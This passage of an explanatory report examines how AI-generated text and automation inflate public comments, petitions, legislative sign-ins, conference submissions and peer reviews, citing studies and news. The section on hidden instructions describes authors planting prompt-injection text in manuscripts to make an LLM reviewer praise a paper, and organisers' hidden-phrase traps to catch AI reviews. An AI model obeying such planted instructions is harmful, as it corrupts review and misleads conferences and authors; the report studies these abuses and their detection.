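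Some evidence casts doubt on the denial. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger contrasted CiviClick with platforms that send standard form letters, and credited the company's success partly to "personalized 1-to-1 messages". Futurism reported that CiviClick advertises an AI message generator that randomises text and offers unlimited subject lines and bodies. Such a generator would defeat software that looks for near-copies. But CiviClick may not use it for every client, and a writer with a dozen templates could also have produced personalised messages. The misdirected thanks to Nastri could be a model's error or a careless mail merge.

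Whether a person or a model wrote the South Coast emails matters less for the residents than for what we can learn about AI from the case. Sending a letter in someone's name without their consent is wrong either way, and the net neutrality campaigns had already done it on a far larger scale. The emails are therefore weak evidence that AI changes what such a campaign can do, though they may be better evidence of how a board reacts to one.

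### Whether the emails changed the vote

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. A UCLA observer of the meeting recalled in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) that many board members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes. One of them, the mayor pro tem of Yorba Linda, said constituents were ready to run him out of town. Klink said the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide".

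None of these witnesses is neutral. Consultants claim victories to attract new clients, and the observer supported the rules. Clevinger even described the result as a win by one vote, when the margin was two. If one opponent had changed sides, the vote would have been tied at 6–6, so the emails could explain the rules' defeat only if they swayed at least two members.

The board was also under other pressure. The federal prosecutor for the region, a Trump appointee, had warned that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. The gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors to testify and pass resolutions against the rules, and Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. About 250 people joined the meeting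 in person or online, many of them worried about the cost of new appliances and wiring. Board members may have meant these people when they cited concerned citizens. The board also received thousands of comments in favour of the rules, according to California Environmental Voters, a group that campaigned for them.

The emails could therefore plausibly have changed the outcome, but this has not been established. Even if every sender was genuine, the number of emails was weak evidence of public opinion. Twenty thousand emails amount to about one for every 850 residents, and they came after a paid campaign had approached half a million people. Clevinger said that such campaigns fail mainly for lack of money and planning. If that is right, the number of emails a board receives depends partly on the organiser's budget.

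### Speak4 and the Bay Area

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the regional air district had adopted a plan to phase out gas water heaters and was considering when to enforce it. The Common Sense Coalition, organised by the business-backed Bay Area Council, sent emails to the district through Speak4, a platform that also advertises AI features. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the emails in their names. One, a San Pablo resident, called the letter forged. Green (2026) reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company had sent at least 85 letters.

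The coalition has said its campaign did not use AI, according to a correction to a Los Angeles Times commentary that the Star-Telegram also carried. As in southern California, the stronger allegation is about names rather than who or what wrote the text.

In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Green reports that regulators had taken note of local opposition, and that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 between April and June. The council did not say what the money was for. It probably did not pay for the disputed emails, since Takemura dates the Speak4 campaign to 2025. The staff may also have had other reasons for recommending the delay. Though 85 letters would be far fewer than 20,000, a district that normally hears from few residents might still notice them.

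Officials elsewhere have had the same problem. Two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named in them had not written them. CiviClick had helped produce that campaign too. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several communities receiving large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. Energy is the most common subject of the known cases, perhaps because energy companies have a lot of money at stake in local decisions, or because environmental reporters have looked for such cases.

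### Why a full inbox favours counting

The two answers to the objection, that politicians respond to volume and that reading time is limited, are connected. At only 30 seconds per email, a South Coast board member would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to read 20,000 emails. Most board members have other jobs, so few if any can have read more than a sample. They could know that 20,000 people appeared to object without knowing what the emails argued. When nobody has time to read the comments, the total is the easiest thing to use, even for an official who believes that arguments should matter more.

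A flood of comments can also do harm when officials ignore how many there are. Suppose that 20 comments in a large docket raise significant points that nobody else makes. Attentive readers who miss one such comment in a hundred will probably find all 20, while tired readers who miss one in twenty can expect to overlook one. The person who wrote the missed comment loses a fair hearing, and an opponent of the rule may gain grounds for a lawsuit. An operator could try to cause such a miss by hiding a specific objection among thousands of fluent letters. This is conjecture so far, but the concerns about litigation that GAO heard suggest why someone might try it.

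Genuine commenters also lose out when officials stop trusting the comments they receive. Dylan Plummer, who campaigns for the Sierra Club, told Planning Magazine that more AI comments make all comments less credible, and that new safeguards will discourage people from taking part. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal and a human verification step for every submission. California's governor approved SB 1159 on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The bill began as Cabaldon's proposal to exclude AI systems from the legal meaning of "person" and "member of the public". Such a definition would let an agency disregard an AI agent that commented as itself. But the South Coast emails carried residents' names, so the district would still have had to find out which residents had agreed.

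## Signature counts as evidence of support

A petition signature adds one person to a total but, unlike a comment on a proposed rule, no new fact or argument. A petition's influence therefore depends mostly on how large the total is and whether the signers are real people.

Thresholds make some signatures matter far more than others. In the British Parliament, a petition gets a government response at 10,000 signatures and is considered for a debate at 100,000. Ten false signatures could therefore get a petition with 99,990 considered for a debate, while 50,000 would make no formal difference to one that already has a million. According to UK Government and Parliament, MPs may decline to debate a subject they have debated recently, and they may take up a petition before it reaches 100,000. They don't consider petitions hosted on other websites, such as Change.org.

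Full Fact's *Is it possible to repeatedly sign a parliamentary petition* explains that signers tick a box to confirm they are eligible, enter a name, email address, country and postcode, and then respond to a verification email. Two people may sign from one email address, because some couples share an account. An operator who wanted 100,000 false signatures would therefore need at least 50,000 addresses, and in practice closer to 100,000, because staff monitor how many signatures share an address. About 1% of signatures on the 2019 petition to revoke Article 50 and cancel Brexit did so. Signers on Parliament's site don't have to prove their identity, although people must sign petitions to recall an MP in person, by post or by proxy.

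### Three ways to gain signatures

An operator who wants more signatures can invent signers, write more or better petitions, or persuade more real people to sign, and AI could help with all three. A threshold only compares the total with a fixed number, so detecting any of these methods depends on other checks.

Invented signers may leave traces, such as disposable email addresses or thousands of signatures in the middle of the night, and staff can then delete those signatures. Staff also reject petitions that repeat an open one. They have no grounds to object to a well-written petition, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

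Fraud checks don't catch signatures won through cheap persuasion, because every signer is real and agreed to sign. It is debatable whether this is an abuse, since petitions exist to gather support and organisers have always campaigned for it. But if agents could contact a million people at almost no cost, the number of signatures would partly measure how many people the operator had reached.

British politicians have had a version of this argument without AI. A petition for a new general election collected 3.02 million signatures after Labour won in 2024. In The Independent's *Calls for general election ballooned after ‘foreign interference’, MP claims*, the Labour MP Yasmin Qureshi suggested that misinformation and campaigners abroad might have produced some of them. A signature from a British resident who signed after reading something false would still be valid. The prime minister ruled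 out an early election anyway, according to Full Fact's *General election petition data doesn’t show it’s been signed with MPs’ names*.

### The 2016 referendum petition

People could invent petition signers before modern AI. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, a petition called for a second referendum, and users of the message board 4chan claimed to have written scripts that signed it automatically. One claimed to have signed 33,000 times while taking a shower, according to IBTimes UK's *EU referendum petition trolled by 4chan pranksters after Brexit poll 'hijacked'* (2016). The House of Commons petitions committee removed about 77,000 signatures, including some that supposedly came from North Korea, Vatican City and Antarctica.

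The confirmation email was a weak obstacle. The security writer Cluley pointed out in *Automated bots bombard EU referendum petition with fake signatures* that a script could supply a throwaway address and open the link seconds later.

The petition had about 3.7 million signatures, so the 77,000 false ones were roughly 2% of the total and made no difference to either threshold. But if 2% of the signatures were false on a petition that showed 101,000, the true total would be about 99,000, and the false signatures would have carried it past the higher threshold. If nobody had removed them, 77,000 false signatures on a petition with little other support would have been more than seven times the number needed for a government response.

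The committee probably caught the clumsiest signers. Someone who used British postcodes and spread the signatures over several days would have been harder to find, and a simple script could have done both. An AI agent's main advantage would be getting past tests designed to stop software, or changing its method when the site blocked it.

### What Parliament's staff check

Officials have described their checks in replies to people who wanted stricter ones. In UK Government and Parliament's *Make petitions online require identifying security to stop petition corruption*, a reply from the 2017–2019 parliament, they say that the site, like paper petitions, aims to make signing easy while discouraging dishonesty. Staff use automated and manual techniques to block bots and disposable email addresses, and they monitor signing patterns. A later reply repeats this description almost word for word.

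The staff deliberately don't tell false signers that they have failed, which should help against an agent that would otherwise keep trying methods until one worked. But officials also decline to discuss the measures in detail, so outsiders can't judge how many false signatures get through.

Limited evidence suggests that the staff are cautious about deleting signatures. The Independent reported that in 2015 they removed 6,208 signatures from a petition for a no-confidence vote because each matched more than one criterion for fraud. According to an official reply published on markavery.info, staff remove signatures only when they are sure the signatures are not genuine. This protects real people with odd email addresses but leaves doubtful signatures in the total.

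### AI drafting on Change.org

The best evidence on whether AI-written petitions do better comes from Change.org, a commercial site where anyone can start a petition. In 2023 it added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 to measure what the tool changed.

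They could do this because the United States, Britain and Canada received full access ten weeks before Australia. A difference-in-differences design compares how much each group changed. If petitions grew by 10 words in Australia and by 40 words in the other three countries over the same weeks, the tool's estimated effect is the extra 30 words. This is valid only if the countries would have changed in parallel without the tool, as they had before the launch. The table gives the main estimates.

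| Measure | Usual level | Estimated effect of access to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words before the tool | 55 words longer |
| Median reading level | US school grade 8 before the tool | 1.5 grades harder |
| Average similarity between petitions, from −1 to 1 | 0.583 before the tool | 0.055 higher |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | About 27% ever receive one | 1.1 points lower, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |
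| Share reaching 10 signatures | 28% of all petitions | 4.7 points lower |

The wording also became more bureaucratic. Verbs such as "stop" and "let" had dominated petition titles, but "implement" and "establish" became much more common after the tool became available.

People who rated a sample of the petitions, without being asked about success, scored those written with access to the tool almost a full standard deviation higher on both writing quality and persuasiveness. Good writing had predicted success before the tool was introduced, but afterwards it predicted success only weakly, or even predicted failure. One plausible reason is that a careful petition used to come from somebody who cared enough to promote it.

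Corpus and colleagues suggest three explanations. The tool may improve the prose without adding the local knowledge a campaign needs, readers may distrust text that sounds like AI, or people may feel less attached to a petition they did not write and share it less. They could not test these against one another. Distrust seems likely to explain the least, because the site did not tell readers at the time that a petition might be AI-written, though some may have guessed from the style.

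There is some direct evidence that petitions drafted with the tool can lack substance. The Transparency Project, which had received an enquiry about a survey it never conducted, tried the tool on complaints about the English family courts. After two lines of input, one draft cited a 2018 survey by a legal publisher in which 70% of parents were dissatisfied. The Transparency Project could find no such survey. Anyone who signed because of that figure would have added to the petition's signature count on the basis of an invented fact.

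The study also followed 4,553 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between petitions, 30% of first petitions and 25% of second petitions received a comment within a month. People who had access both times also did worse on their second petition, so the tool may not have caused the drop. The comparison between countries is more convincing, but the safest reading of it is only that the tool did not help.

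### From drafting to campaigning

Corpus and colleagues studied people who had access to an AI writing tool but chose a cause and clicked a button themselves. They measured the effect of having access to the tool rather than of using it, though they estimate that more than half of the petitions written with access used it. No agent in the study decided to start a petition, created an account or looked for signers. The results therefore apply to only one of the three ways to gain signatures, writing more or better petitions, and suggest that it works poorly.

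The number of people writing petitions did not rise either, and stayed within the range forecast from earlier trends. In the courts, by contrast, easier drafting seems to have brought in new claimants. A court claim may be worth money to the person who files it, whereas Change.org does not pay people to write petitions, and authors still have to find people to sign. The forecast is weaker evidence than the comparison between countries, because participation in Australia had been following a different trend and could not serve as a control.

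An agent might be more useful for finding signers. At the response rate of the South Coast email campaign, which obtained about one email for every 25 people it contacted, reaching 100,000 signatures would take 2.5 million contacts. An agent could make each contact cheaper, and might improve the response rate by writing to each person about their own town or job. The Change.org study doesn't show whether this would work, since it tested neither promotion nor persuasion and measured success as ten signatures. It also covers a 2023 tool that wrote a single draft, and today's agents can do much more.

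### The sign-ins on Washington's income tax

In early 2026 the Washington State legislature considered a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. Opponents outnumbered supporters by about ten to one in the legislature's online records. Supporters of the tax then reported that about 37,000 of the opposing entries were suspect.

The entries were sign-ins for committee hearings. People who don't want to testify can register as "pro" or "con" on an online form, and the legislature tallies the positions. The form asks for a name, address and contact details and lets people add written testimony, with no apparent check that any of this is accurate (The Spokesman-Review, *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition*, 2026). No threshold applies to the total, but Republican lawmakers repeatedly cited it as evidence that the bill was unpopular.

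The figure of 37,000 comes from Invest in Washington Now's *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations*. The group, which campaigned for the tax, counted 15,573 duplicate sign-ins for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing, or 37,824 in total. It had also confirmed more than 100 cases in which someone registered another person as an opponent without permission. Those registered included Victoria Hunt, a state senator who co-sponsored the bill, and a union official whose entry arrived at 4:32 a.m., while he was asleep.

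These denials are good evidence of impersonation, but a duplicate name is much weaker. Washington has roughly 800 people called John Smith, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Duplicates Are Not the Problem*, and the form did not confirm submissions, so some people probably submitted twice. Some names appeared 50 or 100 times, which makes innocent explanations less likely for them.

The legislature has not separated the two problems. In Washington House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026), Berg, who chairs the House Finance Committee, referred to "potentially tens of thousands of instances of fraudulent or duplicate data". She told FOX 13 Seattle, in *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*, that nearly 200 people had contacted the committee and that staff then looked for duplicates with an ordinary text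 search. The House chief clerk began an investigation, but no findings seem to have been published.

False entries do not account for the margin, even on the assumption least favourable to the opponents. More than 100,000 people appeared as opponents for the House hearing and fewer than 10,000 as supporters or undecided, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026). Removing all 22,251 duplicates from the opponents' total would still leave a ratio of almost eight to one. The opponents' own campaign said it had verified 101,062 of 115,028 House entries, according to the talk-radio station KVI (2026), which did not explain how.

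There were oddities among the supporters too. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026) found 934 entries in favour of the tax between 1 and 6 a.m. on a single night, with no repeated names. The blog calculates that about 60 names should have repeated and infers that somebody submitted a prepared list. That calculation assumes a pool of names about as small as the group of known supporters. If the names came from 250,000 equally common ones, which is plausible in a state of 7.8 million people, fewer than two repeats would be expected, so the hour is more suspicious than the lack of repeats.

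Even a genuine total would have been a poor measure of opinion. KUOW notes that sign-ins mainly reflect how well interest groups organise, and Washington Senate Republicans' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* credited the numbers to "an effective grassroots call to action". The House committee still recommended the bill, and the tax became law. The Spokesman-Review's *WA income tax foes file signatures to get repeal measure on ballot* (2026) reported that in July opponents handed in more than 500,000 signatures for a ballot measure to repeal the tax, nearly double the number required.

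### Why AI is hard to find in a count

*Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) described the Washington campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. The official statements do not mention AI. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* reported that Invest in Washington Now suspected automated tools because many entries arrived within seconds of each other. But when hundreds of people sign in every hour, some will sign in seconds apart by chance, and automation need not involve AI.

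The form had a CAPTCHA test, but Unmitigated Risk reports that commercial services pay people to solve such tests by hand and charge $1 to $3 per thousand. Getting past the test 37,824 times would cost between $38 and $113. The public records lack internet addresses, so they would look much the same whether the false names came from an AI agent, a script using a solving service, or a few people typing by hand.

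The small number of documented cases is hard to interpret. Petition systems are plainly open to false signers, but neither the British petition nor the Washington sign-ins provides evidence that an AI agent signed anything. Agents may be signing unnoticed, since a name and postcode show no writing style. It is at least as likely that operators rarely use agents, because a simple script can already fill in the form.

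## Fixed acceptance rates and unpaid review in science

Many scientific conferences accept a similar share of submissions every year, so a fake paper could raise other papers' chances of acceptance.

Peer review has depended on authors submitting only work they stand behind, since a paper takes months to write and a bad one can damage its author's reputation. It has also depended on reviewers, who are usually unpaid, reading what they judge, since they could hardly write a plausible review otherwise. An AI agent can now write a paper that no author has checked, and a reviewer can submit an AI-written review of a paper that no person has read.

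Most of the evidence comes from three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They review full papers, and researchers often value acceptance there as highly as publication in a journal. An area chair oversees each paper's reviewers and recommends a decision. The organisers can "desk-reject" a paper, usually for breaking a rule, without completing the normal review.

### How fake papers could help real ones

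Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, describe an operator who submits many hopeless AI-written papers to help a few real ones. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted papers divided by the number submitted, and the fakes inflate the second number, the denominator. Suppose a conference always accepts a share *a* of its submissions, and *N_a* fakes join *N_h* human papers:

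1. The conference accepts *a* × (*N_h* + *N_a*) papers in total.
2. Reviewers reject all the fakes, so every one of these places goes to a human paper.
3. Dividing by *N_h* gives the acceptance rate for human papers, *a* × (1 + *N_a*/*N_h*).

A conference that accepts a fixed 25% of submissions will accept 2,500 of 10,000 human papers. If 1,000 fake papers are also submitted and all are rejected, it accepts 25% of 11,000, or 2,750, and the acceptance rate for human papers rises to 27.5%. The extra 250 papers would otherwise have narrowly missed acceptance.

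The second step needs fakes that are good enough to count as submissions but bad enough to be rejected. If reviewers accepted a share *f* of the fakes, the human acceptance rate would be *a* + (*a* − *f*) × *N_a*/*N_h*. Accepting 5% of the fakes in the example would reduce the human rate from 27.5% to 27%, and accepting 25% would eliminate the gain. Most fakes would probably have been rejected in late 2025. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) found that papers submitted to ICLR 2026 scored lower on average the more AI-written text they contained. Better models would make this gaming less effective because their papers would take some of the extra places.

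### What an extra acceptance would cost

An operator with ten real papers could expect 2.5 acceptances without the fakes and 2.75 with them. The operator therefore gains 0.25 of the 250 extra places, and other authors get the rest.

Shan and colleagues cite a cost of $2.33 to generate a paper and estimate that submitting it costs less than $1, for a total of roughly $3.30 per fake. A thousand fakes would cost about $3,300, which comes to about $13,000 per extra acceptance. Sending more fakes would not lower the cost per extra acceptance. If a fake costs *k* and the operator has *n* real papers, that cost is *k* × *N_h* / (*n* × *a*), which does not depend on the number of fakes.

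The price depends heavily on the other quantities in the example. The $2.33 figure comes from GPT-4o, an old model, and Shan and colleagues also mention a system that wrote papers for about $15 each. Conferences can be much larger than the one in the example. ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers and accepted 26.6% of them (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The table changes one part of the example at a time.

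| Change to the example | Cost of one extra acceptance |
|---|---|
| None | About $13,000 |
| Each fake costs $15 | $60,000 |
| The conference has the size and acceptance rate of ICML 2026 | About $31,000 |
| The operator has 100 real papers | About $1,300 |
| The human papers compete in a pool of 500 with its own 25% rate | About $660 |

The last two rows suggest that flooding a conference with fake papers might be worthwhile for paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fraudulent papers, because they could have hundreds under review at once. A small conference, or a subject area whose chairs kept to a separate acceptance rate, would be cheaper to flood than a large conference. Shan and colleagues add that an operator could resubmit rejected fakes to the next conference at almost no cost.

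Knowing which papers were borderline would help the operator even more. If all ten of its papers were among the 250 just below the cut-off, the fakes would get all ten accepted, at $330 each. But the operator would have to predict the reviewers' scores, which could be difficult. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the outcome depended a lot on which reviewers a paper got.

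A simpler strategy for an operator who only wants publications is to hope that reviewers accept some of the fakes by mistake. Emi calls this "spray and pray". At $3.30 per fake, it would cost less than $13,000 per acceptance if more than about one in 4,000 got through.

Conference rules impose requirements that the $3.30 doesn't cover. ICML requires each paper to nominate a qualified reviewer, so a thousand fake papers by invented authors would need enough people, real or convincingly invented, with suitable publication records. Under the definition of an exploitable rule used so far, inventing authors and results would be forgery anyway. An operator could stay within the rules only by submitting weak but honest papers under real names, which would put those people's reputations at risk.

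Nobody has documented such an attack, which Shan and colleagues present as a potential threat. The closest reported behaviour is at ICLR, whose organisers said in November 2025 that they knew of possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper. Those authors were probably trying to give their own work more chances.

Flooding a conference would cost much less if the goal were sabotage. Reviewers at ICML 2026 wrote 90,822 reviews of 23,918 papers in the main track, or 3.8 per paper. At that rate, a thousand fake papers would require 3,800 reviews from other people and cost the operator less than a dollar per review.

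### Whether the rate is really fixed

The argument depends on conferences accepting more papers when submissions rise. Shan and colleagues collected the acceptance rates of 25 conferences from 2021 to 2025. At NeurIPS the rate averaged 25.53%, with a standard deviation (a measure of year-to-year variation) of only 0.53 percentage points. At ICML it averaged 25.17%, with a larger standard deviation of 2.84 points. Shan and colleagues call the stability of acceptance rates an implicit policy choice.

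But an acceptance rate can be stable without a policy that fixes it. If reviewers apply a fixed standard and the mix of good and bad papers stays the same, the rate will stay the same. Hopeless fakes would then lower the overall rate without improving any other paper's chances. NeurIPS's organisers describe their decisions in roughly this way. Their *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 24.52% of 21,575 papers, that this was on par with previous years, and that the size of the venue played a negligible role. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, reviewers need not match the conference's acceptance rate. But reviewers who see five average papers and one good one may judge the good one more generously than they would among stronger papers.

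Recent surges in submissions provide a rough test of whether acceptance rates stay fixed. ICLR's submissions rose by 68% in a year, from 11,603 to 19,525. According to ICLR (2026), the conference accepted 5,355 of them, or 27.4%, compared with an average of 31.15% in the data from Shan and colleagues. At that average, it would have accepted about 730 more papers. At ICML, by contrast, submissions almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, but the 2026 rate was still within two percentage points of the earlier average. An operator therefore couldn't count on the rate staying fixed at every conference. Organisers could remove the incentive entirely by deciding in advance how many papers to accept.

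The acceptance rate also depends on which papers the organisers count. ICLR's 27.4% rate counts 5,042 withdrawn and 779 desk-rejected papers as submissions. Among papers that received a decision, the rate was about 39%. If organisers aimed to accept a steady share of these, fake papers would help only if they were neither withdrawn nor desk-rejected before the decision.

### More papers and more grant applications

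Submissions have grown quickly without any known attack. At ICML they rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, from 3,182 to 6,730. The increase was smaller at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which reported 985 papers, up 21.3% in a year (FAccT, 2026). AI research was growing before chatbots could write papers, so some of this increase would have happened without them.

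More direct evidence comes from *Organization Science*, a management journal. DSHR's Blog's *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes an analysis by Gartenberg and colleagues, who found that total submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared, while the number with little or no AI-written text fell. They conclude that AI drove the increase. That is plausible, but many authors who would have submitted a paper anyway now use AI to write it, so AI-assisted papers outnumber additional papers.

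Growth also makes reviewing less reliable. NeurIPS recruited more first-time area chairs in 2025, and its organisers noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a discussion with authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. Persistence can therefore help an author in peer review, much as it can help an editor in a Wikipedia dispute. An author with an AI agent could answer every objection at length, although the organisers did not say whether AI had written any of the replies.

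Research funders are under similar pressure. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, writing in *Nature*, collected figures from 12 funders. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, published by RoRI, the research institute that Wilsdon directs, puts the increase in applications at 17% between 2022 and 2024 and 57% between 2022 and 2025. Growth over the three years ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

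Judging by the two totals, applications grew by about a third in 2025 alone, well after ChatGPT's release. More capable AI tools could explain the timing, but so could tighter university budgets or changes to the programmes. Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part but write that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" its role, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools*, from the news service Science|Business, also mentions other causes for the rise in proposals to the EU's main research programme. It reports success rates as low as 2% for some calls.

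Extra applications make grants harder to win, whereas fake submissions would make it easier for real papers to be accepted. A funder usually has a fixed budget, so the number of awards stays the same however many people apply. If 500 people apply for 100 grants, 20% succeed, but if applications rise by 57%, to 785, fewer than 13% do. Denominator gaming would therefore only hurt the operator. Each applicant can still gain by sending more applications, but if everyone does so, nobody gains and the reviewers have 57% more to read.

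Reviewers may also find it harder to tell the applications apart. According to Times Higher Education, 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20% in 2018. The ideas may have improved, but if AI has only improved the writing, reviewers have lost an easy way to reject weak applications. A study of American grant proposals supports the second explanation. The study found that growing use of language models had made proposals more generic and more likely to repeat earlier projects, as Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reported.

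### How many reviews AI writes

The estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 comes from Emi's analysis of all the reviews, which classified 15,899 as fully AI-generated and more than half as involving some AI. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector used in the analysis, and so has an interest in showing that it is useful. To check the detector, Emi also ran it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it labeled none of them fully AI-generated.

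Partial AI use is harder to measure. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) notes that its figures mainly reflect reviews with minimal human editing, and so probably underestimate AI assistance. Detectors can also overestimate AI use. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors, which frequently classified human-written reviews as AI-written when AI had only polished the text.

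ICML 2026 makes it possible to compare several measures. The conference assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. The conservative policy prohibited AI. The permissive one let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Kim and colleagues report three estimates of how often reviewers under the conservative policy used AI anyway:

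- A trap that the organisers had hidden in the papers caught about 1.5% of the reviews.
- In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under this policy admitted using AI.
- Pangram's detector classified only about half of a sample of reviews as human-written.

The trap caught only reviewers who gave the paper to an AI system and copied its output with little change, so 1.5% is a minimum. The survey excluded people the organisers had already caught, and some respondents may not have admitted using AI. The detector may have flagged reviews edited with permitted spelling and grammar checkers, some of which now rely on language models. The true share is uncertain, but it is much more than 1.5%.

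Respondents who admitted questionable uses of AI often blamed their workload. Of the reviewers who used AI, 76% said it saved them time. Review can thus become a formality even though every paper still receives its reviews.

### Whether AI changes the decision

Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment at ICML. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved a random 10%, or 1,686 papers, to reviewers under the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one, a difference that could be due to chance. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

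In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned willing reviewers to the two policies and looked at 940 papers that both groups had reviewed. The average scores again hardly differed.

By these measures, allowing limited AI use did little harm, but the results are weaker evidence about AI-written reviews, because the experiment compared policies and many reviewers broke theirs. In the second comparison, the detector classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35% under the permissive one, a difference of only 13 percentage points. If AI had raised the score by half a point in each of the additional reviews it influenced, the average would have risen by about 0.06 points, which is within the experiment's margin of error.

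Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and suggested that reviewers were relying on AI for their judgement as well as their writing. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more lenient anyway.

### Hidden instructions and the organisers' traps

If a reviewer lets an AI system judge a paper, the author can try to influence the system. Some authors have put hidden text in their manuscripts instructing a language model to write a favourable review. A person reading the page would not normally see it, so this works only on reviews that break the second assumption. NeurIPS forbids such instructions. ICLR treats them as collusion if they lead to a positive AI-written review, because the author and the reviewer have then both contributed to a corrupt result.

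Conference organisers have used the same technique to catch reviewers. The table compares how the three conferences enforced their rules on reviewing in 2026.

| Conference | What reviewers could do with AI | How organisers looked for violations | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Use it if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the review | Ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as fully AI-written | Removal of reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews |
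| ICML | Nothing under one policy, limited help under the other | Hid instructions in the papers | Rejection of 497 papers submitted by reviewers who broke the ban |
| NeurIPS main track | Background research, but no uploading of papers to outside chatbots | Hid instructions in the papers | Possible sanctions, including rejection of the reviewer's own papers for gross negligence |

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how ICML's trap worked. For each paper, the organisers chose two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction telling any language model to include both in its review. The list allows more than 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer would almost never use both chosen phrases by accident. A person also checked every flagged review. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews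 at 1 in 10,000.

The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these people, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting a paper, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections also penalized co-authors who may have known nothing about the AI use.

If the survey respondents were typical, about 2,400 other reviewers broke the ban undetected, so the trap caught roughly one offender in six. It probably cannot work as well again, because reviewers who know about it can easily get around it, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

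Some reviewers objected when NeurIPS organisers used hidden instructions a few months later. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reported the computer scientist Sören Auer's argument that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship reviewing depends on. Auer had rejected a paper because its hidden text seemed to be the authors' attempt to cheat, and withdrew the objection only after finding similar text in a second paper. Reviewers who noticed the text in just one paper might not have realised their mistake. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of careless AI reviews.

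### Checking the authors

The ICLR conference let authors use AI on their papers if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Its organisers looked for references to nonexistent publications, which are good evidence that an author has not checked the paper. Their software made many mistakes, such as flagging real papers whose titles the authors had translated. The organisers therefore had at least three people examine a flagged submission before rejecting it, and authors could appeal. This method is fair to careful authors who use AI, but it takes a lot of already scarce human attention.

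NeurIPS's main track likewise lets authors use any tool as long as they ensure the content is correct. Its separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required people to write the papers substantially themselves. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the track's organisers rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, relying mainly on Pangram's detector. For another 123, they asked the authors to prove compliance, for example with a version history showing that the ideas were there before AI edited the text.

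As with Wikipedia's presumptive removal, the organisers put the burden of proof on the contributor. They argue that authors who submit AI-written text leave reviewers with the work of checking it. But an author who used AI only to improve the English may not have saved the earlier drafts that would prove it. The organisers tested how the detector responds to different kinds of editing on only ten passages. It flagged none of the permitted edits, but that sample is too small to rule out occasional mistakes.

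### When AI feedback helps

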